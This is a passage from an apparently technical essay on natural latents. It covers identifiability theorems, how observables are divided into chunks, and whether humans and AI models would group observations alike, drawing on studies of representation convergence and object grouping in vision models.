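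Using a score to derive the division may lead to a regress, because we then need a reason to prefer that score. Appealing to simplicity doesn't end the regress. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position*, a paper about machine learning in science, that a preference for simple explanations is itself an identifying assumption, since it selects one of many explanations that fit the data equally well. McCormick asks researchers to state which kind of simplicity they mean, such as short descriptions or sparse connections, and which other explanations would fit the data without that preference.

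The regress doesn't necessarily defeat the derivation, because Alice and Bob could agree on one scoring rule and apply it to every vessel and every die, instead of agreeing on each division separately. If the rule is based on description length, the choice of programming language also has a limited effect, because the shortest descriptions of the same data in two languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator between them, however much data there is. With enough data, the evidence will usually outweigh that difference. But the difference can still decide between two divisions with similar scores, and for a single throw of the sixteen-sided die, the translator would be far longer than the 21 bits needed to specify f.

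Scoring every division is also impossible in practice, because a hundred detectors can be divided into two chunks in 2^99 − 1 ways, or about 6 × 10^29, even before we consider any re-encoding. A program would have to exploit some regularity in the score or consider only a small family of divisions, such as compact regions of the vessel, and choosing that family would reintroduce locality as an assumption.

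### A third chunk in place of redundancy

Statisticians and econometricians have found conditions weaker than those for a natural latent. In 2008, Yingyao Hu and Susanne Schennach published a method that uses three chunks that are independent given the latent. No chunk has to determine the latent, so the method requires mediation but not redundancy.

Three of the toy detectors are enough to show how it works. The gas is hot or cold with equal probability, and each detector is right 80% of the time, but we don't know any of these numbers. We couldn't recover them from two detectors, because the joint distribution of two readings has only three free parameters, while the model has five: the probability of "hot", and each detector's probability of reading "fast" at each temperature. With three detectors, the joint distribution and the model both have seven.

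First we tabulate how often each combination of readings occurs on detectors 1 and 2. Then we make a second table using only the vessels where detector 3 reads "fast", without rescaling the figures.

| Detectors 1 and 2 | All vessels | Detector 3 also "fast" |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Fast, slow | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Slow, fast | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Slow, slow | 0.34 | 0.08 |

Write each column as a 2 by 2 matrix, M for all vessels and F for the rest. Because the detectors are independent given the temperature, both matrices have the same ingredients:

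M = A·D·B and F = A·E·D·B.

The columns of A are detector 1's probabilities when the gas is hot and when it is cold, and B holds the same figures for detector 2, one temperature per row. D contains the probabilities of hot and cold, and E contains detector 3's probability of reading "fast" at each temperature. Multiplying F by the inverse of M cancels everything about detector 2:

F·M⁻¹ = A·E·A⁻¹.

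For these figures, F·M⁻¹ has the rows (0.84, −0.16) and (0.16, 0.16). Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches the vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged, are 0.8 and 0.2, which are detector 3's two probabilities. Those vectors, scaled so that the entries of each add up to 1, are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), which are detector 1's probabilities. We have recovered the hidden numbers from the readings alone, but we still don't know which temperature to call "hot".

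This temperature doesn't qualify as a natural latent, because a single detector reveals too little about it. It becomes identifiable here partly because the third detector adds data and partly because the method allows Bob fewer models. Wentworth and Lorell would let him use the readings of detectors 1 and 2 as his latent, since all three detectors are independent once we know those readings. The method rules this out because it requires each detector to respond to the latent's values in linearly independent ways, and a detector with two possible readings can't do that for four values. The result is weaker in one respect, because it gives the probabilities but not the temperature of a particular vessel.

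*Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states the general theorem, in which linear operators replace the matrices so that the latent can be continuous. Hu and Schennach also assumed a known scale for the latent, for instance that the average reading of one chunk equals the latent. Zheng and colleagues drop this assumption and prove that the latent is still unique up to an invertible function. The noise may depend on the latent, and the mixing function need not be invertible. Separating the latent's components requires either a sparsity condition or an auxiliary variable with 2n + 1 suitable values.

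### Chunks that nobody has labelled

The theorem requires that the observed variables "can be split into three parts" with the right properties, but the existence of such a division doesn't ensure that Alice's and Bob's latents match if they don't know which division it is. Suppose there are three detectors on the vessel, and three more that report, with the same error rate, whether a lamp in another room is on. Alice puts two of the vessel detectors in chunks of their own and everything else in the third chunk. Given the temperature, her chunks are independent, and each depends on it. Bob does the same with the lamp detectors, and his latent is the state of the lamp. They agree on the distribution of all six readings and both satisfy the theorem's conditions, but neither latent gives any information about the other.

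So the uniqueness proof requires both models to use the same three chunks. Alice and Bob could instead agree on how many values the latent has. If it must have four, every division that meets the conditions puts one detector of each kind in each chunk, and the latent is always the temperature together with the lamp.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) go further in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*. Their theory assumes that the three chunks exist, but their learning method doesn't use them. They also allow the chunks to remain somewhat dependent given the latent. In their example, the latent is a patient's lung cancer and the data are a chest X-ray. How deeply the patient breathed in affects several regions of the image, so these regions are dependent even given the state of the disease.

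The extra dependence disturbs the matrix F·M⁻¹, or the corresponding operator, and therefore shifts its eigenvalues, which are 0.8 and 0.2 in the toy example. If each moves by less than 0.3, they can't meet, and we can still tell which belongs to which temperature. The first theorem of Li and colleagues uses this idea to establish what they call precise identifiability. It is precise only in the sense that each value of the learned latent corresponds to one true value. The disturbed eigenvalues no longer equal the detector's true probabilities.

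The condition also requires a gap between eigenvalues. For a continuous latent such as the exact temperature, the probability of a given reading normally varies smoothly, so some eigenvalues are arbitrarily close together and the gap is zero. The first theorem is therefore useful mainly for discrete latents, even though Li and colleagues state it for continuous ones.

Their second theorem doesn't need the gap. It bounds the error ε in the recovered latent, up to an invertible function, by

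ε ≤ (κ·P + κ̂·P̂)/c.

Here P is an upper bound on the disturbance that the extra dependence causes in the true model, and κ, which is at least 1, measures how much the calculation can amplify it. κ̂ and P̂ are the same quantities for the learned model. The constant c measures how strongly a change in the latent affects the distribution of one of the chunks. If κ·P and κ̂·P̂ are both 0.02 and c is 0.5, the error is at most 0.08. The proof is short because it assumes the hardest part, which is that the two models' latents are close whenever their distributions for that chunk are similar.

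In simulations, the method recovered the latents better than five others, including one that assumes the chunks are independent given the latent. However, it separates the components by looking for latents that each influence few of the observed numbers. Like other methods based on sparsity, it therefore needs the separate readings, though not the names of the chunks.

### Recovering the groups themselves

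None of these methods returns a division. An appendix to McCormick's paper describes what it would take to recover one. It makes three assumptions about an unknown grouping of the readings:

- Each group depends only on its own latent, and the groups are independent given all the latents.
- Each group reveals enough about its latent.
- The latents of different groups are dependent, directly or through a chain of other groups.

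The readings should then determine the grouping, up to the names of the groups. McCormick explicitly presents this as a template, not a theorem. He instead proves that even when we know the groups, the readings determine each group's latent at most up to an invertible function, with or without noise.

The template would need further assumptions to become a theorem. McCormick allows measurement without noise, so we can take any division and let each group's latent be the group's own readings. Each group then depends only on its own latent and determines it completely. If the groups are dependent, so are the latents. For the four registers, six of the seven divisions satisfy all three assumptions this way, and the seventh fails only because its groups are independent. Wentworth and Lorell did the same when they let Bob choose X1 itself as his latent.

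Stronger assumptions do make the grouping recoverable. Suppose two rooms contain two thermometers each, but there is no record of which thermometer is in which room. Each thermometer shows its room's temperature plus an independent error. The two temperatures have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, so thermometers in the same room have a covariance of 1, and those in different rooms have a covariance of 0.5. There are three ways to sort the thermometers into pairs. Multiplying the covariances of the two pairs gives 1 × 1 = 1 for the correct pairing and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for each of the others, so the correct pairing is the one whose product differs from the other two. If the thermometers differ in sensitivity, all three products change by the same factor and the test still works. Factor analysts have used comparisons of this kind since the early twentieth century.

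The test relies on linear measurements, with one latent behind each thermometer, and on having the thermometers' own readings. Suppose all four are equally accurate, and the logger stores the sum and the difference of two thermometers from different rooms instead of their separate readings. The three products become 0, 0.75 and −0.75. No two are equal, so the test finds no grouping, although the file contains the same information as before.

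## Whether humans and AIs would divide the observables alike

An AI that records the same thermometers as its operators might still group the readings differently. Suppose now that Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, and that they have the same raw observations and the same distribution over them. As stated, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires them to divide the observables in the same way. But its proof still works if they disagree a good deal about the boundaries, so their divisions may not need to match exactly.

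### How much agreement is enough

If Alice has a natural latent Λ over many small chunks, and Bob merges these into two or more larger chunks, Λ is still natural over Bob's chunks. Each large chunk contains at least one small chunk, which determines Λ. The small chunks are independent given Λ, so separate groups of them are independent too. Approximate natural latents also remain approximately natural. A larger chunk leaves no more uncertainty about Λ than any small chunk inside it, and merging cannot raise the mediation error, because dependence within a merged chunk no longer counts.

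If Bob's chunks are unions of Alice's, her latent is also natural over his chunks, and any natural latent he finds must be isomorphic to hers. If his chunks split hers instead, her latent may not be natural over them. For example, the bias of a die is approximately natural over two batches of 500 rolls, but not over single rolls.

Bob's chunks need not be unions of Alice's. Suppose two of his chunks, B1 and B2, each contain a whole chunk of hers, with A1 inside B1 and A2 inside B2. If his latent M mediates between B1 and B2, it determines her natural latent Λ. The proof is short. Given M, B1 and B2 are independent, so their parts A1 and A2 are independent too. M is therefore a mediator over Alice's own chunks, and every such mediator determines Λ. In bits,

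H(Λ | M) ≤ I(A1; A2 | M) + H(Λ | A1) + H(Λ | A2) ≤ I(B1; B2 | M) + H(Λ | A1) + H(Λ | A2),

because the parts of two chunks can't share more information than the whole chunks do.

This guarantee holds in only one direction. In the four-register example, suppose Alice looks only at a and its copy a′, while Bob has a and b in one chunk and both copies in the other. Bob's latent is the pair (a, b), which determines Alice's, but her latent contains no information about b.

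The proof only requires that B1 and B2 each determine Λ, so containment is also stronger than necessary. If Alice divides the hundred detectors into left and right while Bob divides them into odd-numbered and even-numbered, neither of Bob's chunks contains a whole side, but each has fifty detectors, plenty to determine the temperature.

The guarantee can fail when the divisions cut across each other. If Alice separates both pairs of copies in the four registers and Bob keeps each pair together, Alice finds (a, b) and Bob finds only a constant. Bob can still predict all four registers perfectly, because he treats the match between a and a′ as a regularity inside one chunk, which his latent doesn't have to explain.

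Both divisions in the next example are ordinary. Two cameras photograph a room in the morning and again in the evening. Each photograph shows whether the light was on at that time and whether that camera's lens was dusty. Each lens stays either dusty or clean all day. The light's state in the morning, its state in the evening, and the state of each lens are four independent fair bits.

| First chunk | Second chunk | Natural latent |
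|---|---|---|
| Both photographs from the left camera | Both from the right camera | The light, morning and evening |
| Both morning photographs | Both evening photographs | The dust, left and right |
| Left morning and right evening | Left evening and right morning | All four bits |

Place and time are both reasonable ways to divide the photographs. If Alice divides them by place and Bob by time, she discovers the lighting and he discovers the dust, and neither latent gives any information about the other.

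Bob could avoid the problem by using a latent that mediates between the four individual photographs. By the merging argument, this latent would also mediate between any groups of photographs, so it would determine both the light and the dust. The same holds for any AI whose latent mediates between pieces small enough that each of the human's chunks is a union of them, even if the AI doesn't know which chunks the human uses.

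### Reasons to expect a shared division

Humans and AIs both observe the world over time, through sensors that have locations. The earlier exchange about locality was about whether this picks out one way to divide the observables. The merging and containment results don't require Alice and Bob to use identical divisions. They need only two suitable chunks, and may draw the boundaries differently. A latent with many copies, such as the temperature of a gas or the genetic sequence shared by a species of tree, can be recovered from almost any two large samples.

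A reader of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests that the chunks are the part of the theory two agents could most easily share. The chunks concern how the agents interact with the world, whereas each agent's distribution is internal and may be too complicated to compare.

Humans and AIs also have a practical reason to segment. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (2025) describes grouping visual elements into objects as a form of compression, which leaves fewer units to process. People compress the raw image on the retina this way, and artificial agents compress arrays of pixels. If both gain by treating a cup as one thing, both have a reason to find the cup's edges. But compression alone doesn't determine how coarse the pieces should be.

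When two agents see different things, the observables can always be divided into what one sees and what the other sees. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* describes two agents, Alice and Bob, watching a room through cameras in opposite corners. It concludes that any concept they share will usually leave each with some uncertainty that only the other's camera could resolve, and it applies this to humans and AIs. Dividing the observables by who sees them needs no negotiation, but the agents still have to know how their observations are related.

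### Reasons to expect different divisions

Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many vision models receive an image as a grid of square patches. People don't think in either unit. A latent that mediates between all the tokens also mediates between the sentences made of them, so small units aren't an obstacle in themselves. But patches often cross the edges of objects, and a model doesn't have to use a latent that mediates between all the pieces of its input.

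A typical language model predicts each token from the ones before it. Its stored activations for the earlier tokens contain everything it uses to predict the rest, so under its own distribution they mediate between the text so far and the text to come. If one of Alice's paragraphs is in the text so far and another is in the text to come, the containment result applies, and the activations determine any latent that is natural over the two paragraphs. This result is nearly trivial, however, because the activations preserve most of the earlier text, so Bob is again using something close to X1 itself as his latent. The theorem doesn't imply that the model has a compact representation of the topic.

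An AI can also pool readings from many sensors. Suppose the operators of a power grid divide its meter readings by district, while an AI treats each minute's readings from all districts as one chunk. The operators are then dividing the data by place and the AI by time, as with the two cameras. The AI might learn which meters are faulty while the operators learn how demand rises and falls.

The useful division may also depend on an agent's goals and timescale. In a gas, chaos soon destroys almost all the information in the molecules' positions and velocities, so the state now and the state a minute later share little beyond temperature, pressure and volume. Even someone who cares only about where one particular molecule will be in a minute can't use its present position to predict that. But an agent that could measure and act within a trillionth of a second would divide the observables into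 moments a trillionth of a second apart, which would share a great deal of molecular detail that pressure summarizes poorly.

One reply is that capable agents can extend their original senses. People can't see infrared light, for example, but they built thermal cameras that detect it. An agent that has to pursue many goals, including some it doesn't yet know, also has a reason to track quantities at many scales. So a human could plausibly learn an AI's division once it was pointed out. But the two might still use different divisions by default, because any limited agent tracks only a few of the available quantities, and its goals influence which ones.

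Any agreement among today's AI systems may come from human divisions in their training data. Cameras record roughly the wavelengths that people see, photographers frame what people find interesting, and text describes the world in human categories. Inheriting these divisions would make it easier to translate between people and such models, but the agreement would be weak evidence about how a system trained mainly on protein structures or on signals from its own instruments would divide the observables.

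### Do separately trained models converge?

Much of the recent evidence concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks improve, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. Their test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average fraction of those ten images whose captions are among the ten captions.

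Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more images to choose from.

| Image–caption pairs to choose from | Agreement on the ten nearest | Agreement on the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a small collection, both models may match a picture of a car with another car because nothing closer exists. In a large one, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model may find a caption about the same make of car. The score remains stable if the number of neighbours is always 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share coarse categories but arrange the details within them differently. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two vision models, kept their fine-grained agreement in the larger collections. Stronger language models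 had been reported to agree better with vision models, but this trend levelled off among recent language models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many similarity measures give deeper or wider networks higher scores regardless of what the networks have learned. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise concludes that structure converges more than geometry. Koepke and colleagues think the remaining agreement is coarse, because ten neighbours out of about a thousand items still cover a broad category. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026),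 studies using different criteria have reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

These disputes have limited bearing on the division because the score compares whole items, each consisting of an image that somebody framed and a caption that somebody wrote for it. A vision model and a language model could agree perfectly about which street scenes are alike without agreeing on where a car ends and the road begins. The pairing also affects the score, which fell when Koepke and colleagues allowed an image several valid captions, or a caption several images.

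Theorems about convergence also assume a given division of the observables. Nelson and colleagues describe a 2021 result by Roeder and others on models that predict the next token. With unlimited data and perfect training, separate runs learn the same representations just before the output, up to a linear transformation. The result assumes that every run splits the text into the same contexts and next tokens. This is consistent with agents finding equivalent latents when given the same division, but it doesn't show that they would choose the same division.

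### How models and people group a scene

Direct comparisons of segmentation are more relevant. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, showed 72 students photographs with two dots on them and asked whether the dots were on the same object. Each of the 255 photographs had four placements of the dots, making 1,020 trials. The students were right 90% of the time. They were faster when the dots were on the same object, and faster still when they were also close together.

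For each of nine vision models, the researchers trained a small network on about 30,000 other trials to answer the same question from the model's features at the two dots.

| Model | How it was trained | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, transformer | On images without labels | 91.9% |
| DINOv2, transformer | On images without labels | 89.0% |
| MAE, transformer | To fill in hidden parts of images | 80.7% |
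| ImageNet-21K, transformer | To name the object in an image | 72.2% |
| DINOv3, convolutional | To imitate a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% |
| ImageNet-1K, convolutional | To name the object in an image | 60.0% |

The transformers share a basic architecture and all receive patches, so the shape of the input doesn't determine how well a model's features separate objects. The training objective matters a great deal. This makes the argument from patches less worrying, but it also means that two AIs with similar inputs may group them differently.

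The percentages alone don't show that a model divides the scene as people do. The small network learned from object outlines drawn by human annotators, so a high score shows that these outlines can be read from the features. The same features may support other divisions equally well. The researchers also made the task easier by removing photographs in which the intended object was ambiguous. The students heard a tone whenever their answer differed from the annotators'.

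A second measure, which needs no additional training, comes closer to the model's own grouping. Adeli and colleagues checked whether the patches most similar to the one under the central dot belonged to the same object. The models that scored highest also best predicted how long people took to answer, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the nine models. Training four weaker models to copy DINOv3's pattern of similarities between patches raised their accuracy by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points and improved their predictions of reaction times. So at least some models trained without object labels group patches in a way that resembles human perception, although the best still falls short of the agreement between two groups of people.

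In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on four tasks: recognizing objects from silhouettes, picking the odd one out among coloured marks, picking the odd one out among photographs of objects, and counting the colours in a field of points. For the silhouettes, they had the individual answers of ten people, so they could check whether the models and the people made mistakes on the same images.

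The consistency measure corrects for chance agreement. If a model is right 90% of the time and people are right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of images. If they actually match on 80%, the score is (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.23. On the silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people are with one another. Success on one task predicted success on another only weakly to moderately, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. A model can therefore group colours much as people do but group objects quite differently.

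Most of these tasks present things that have already been divided. A silhouette is already cut out from its background, and the odd-one-out tasks present three separate items. They test which pieces belong together, which is closer to Alice and Bob merging small chunks than to finding the chunks. Counting the colours in a field of points is closer to dividing a scene, but Athreya and Malladi had no individual human answers for it, only the published finding that people can handle about 6 to 12 colours. Both studies also use still images, so they don't show whether a language model would divide a story into the same events as a human reader would.

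### When the predictions agree only approximately

Dividing the observables the same way isn't enough if Alice and Bob make slightly different predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which a channel takes in a million random bits, X1, and outputs a million bits, X2. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2^−50.

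Alice's natural latent is X1, and Bob's is a constant. Both have errors of only about 10^6 × 2^−50, or a billionth of a bit. Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none, even though the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the two million bits of observations.

In a more extreme version of the example, the channel carries 2^(m/2) bits and the agents give each other's theories a probability of 2^−m. The divergence is then about m bits and the errors shrink to about 2^(−m/2), but the latents differ by 2^(m/2) bits. A useful general bound therefore cannot depend only on the divergence and the errors.

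The uniqueness proof fails because Alice's latent isn't redundant under Bob's distribution, where the output leaves nearly a million bits of uncertainty about the input.

Some readers of the article doubted that this is a defect. A short paper with a decisive experiment can change how researchers think about the brain, so perhaps 50 bits of evidence should be able to change an agent's concepts. Others doubted that two agents trained on somewhat different data would disagree in this way.

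The harm from a disagreement depends on its size and on the size of the latent. Suppose Alice assigns a probability of 2^−50 to her two chunks giving different values for her latent, and Bob's distribution diverges from hers by 0.01 bits. Bob can then assign such a mismatch a probability of at most about 0.00027. For a latent with two values, such as hot or cold, this adds at most 0.004 bits to the bound on translation. For a million-bit latent, it could add about 270 bits, still a small fraction of the latent's size.

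Small disagreements add up over long observations, though. If two language models diverge by an average of 0.01 bits per word, their distributions over a text of 5,000 words diverge by 50 bits, as much as in the channel example. Their latents may still match, but similar predictions for each word no longer guarantee this. The problem is more serious if the AI predicts much better than the human.

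*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers several remedies, including constructing each latent by resampling, or redrawing each chunk at random given the others. In the channel example, the resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents' interpretations of any particular value differ by only about 100 bits. The article proves a general bound for this construction, but the bound grows with the number of chunks.

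Another remedy is to require that a latent over a weighted mixture of distributions remain approximately natural when the weights change. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* proves that such a latent is also approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture. For the channel, this requirement would disqualify both latents, because when copying and noise are equally likely, X1 has a redundancy error of about half a million bits and the constant has a mediation error of the same size.

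### Replacing probabilities with programs

Wentworth prefers to avoid the problem using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* applies this to a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and orders "one of those". The customer and the bartender are Solomonoff inductors, idealized reasoners that look for the shortest programs to explain their data. The question is how they can mean the same kind of drink after seeing so few examples.

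Each drink is a string of data, x1 to xn, and the two conditions become statements about program length:

- Λ mediates if Λ, together with a separate short program for each drink, gives nearly the shortest description of all the drinks.
- Λ′ is redundant if, for every single drink, Λ′ and one further program give nearly the shortest description of that drink.

If both conditions hold, a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ. Its length depends on how much longer the descriptions are than the shortest possible ones, plus a logarithmic term. As before, two latents that each satisfy both conditions determine each other.

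This version avoids the channel problem because it describes the data that actually occurred. Suppose the output did copy the input. Alice can describe both strings with a million bits and a brief instruction to copy them. Bob considers copying unlikely, so he needs about 50 more bits for the instruction, but using it still shortens his description by nearly a million bits, so he ends up with the same latent as Alice.

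The guarantee requires the agents to have the same data and use the same programming language, or to account for the length of a translator between their languages. Any background knowledge their descriptions rely on must also match. The shortest program is uncomputable in general, so a real person or AI can only approximate it. If a person's best description of the data is thousands of bits longer than necessary, the extra bits count as error and weaken the guarantee. According to a review of *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, the article gives no rigorous examples of such latents and no proof that they exist.

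The article shows how the customer and the bartender can sort drinks into the same kinds, if drinks of one kind share a natural latent and drinks of different kinds share no information. Each links every two drinks that share information, and the connected groups are the kinds. But they must first divide the scene into individual drinks, and the article assumes that both divide it in the same way. It calls this assumption its "most egregious simplification".
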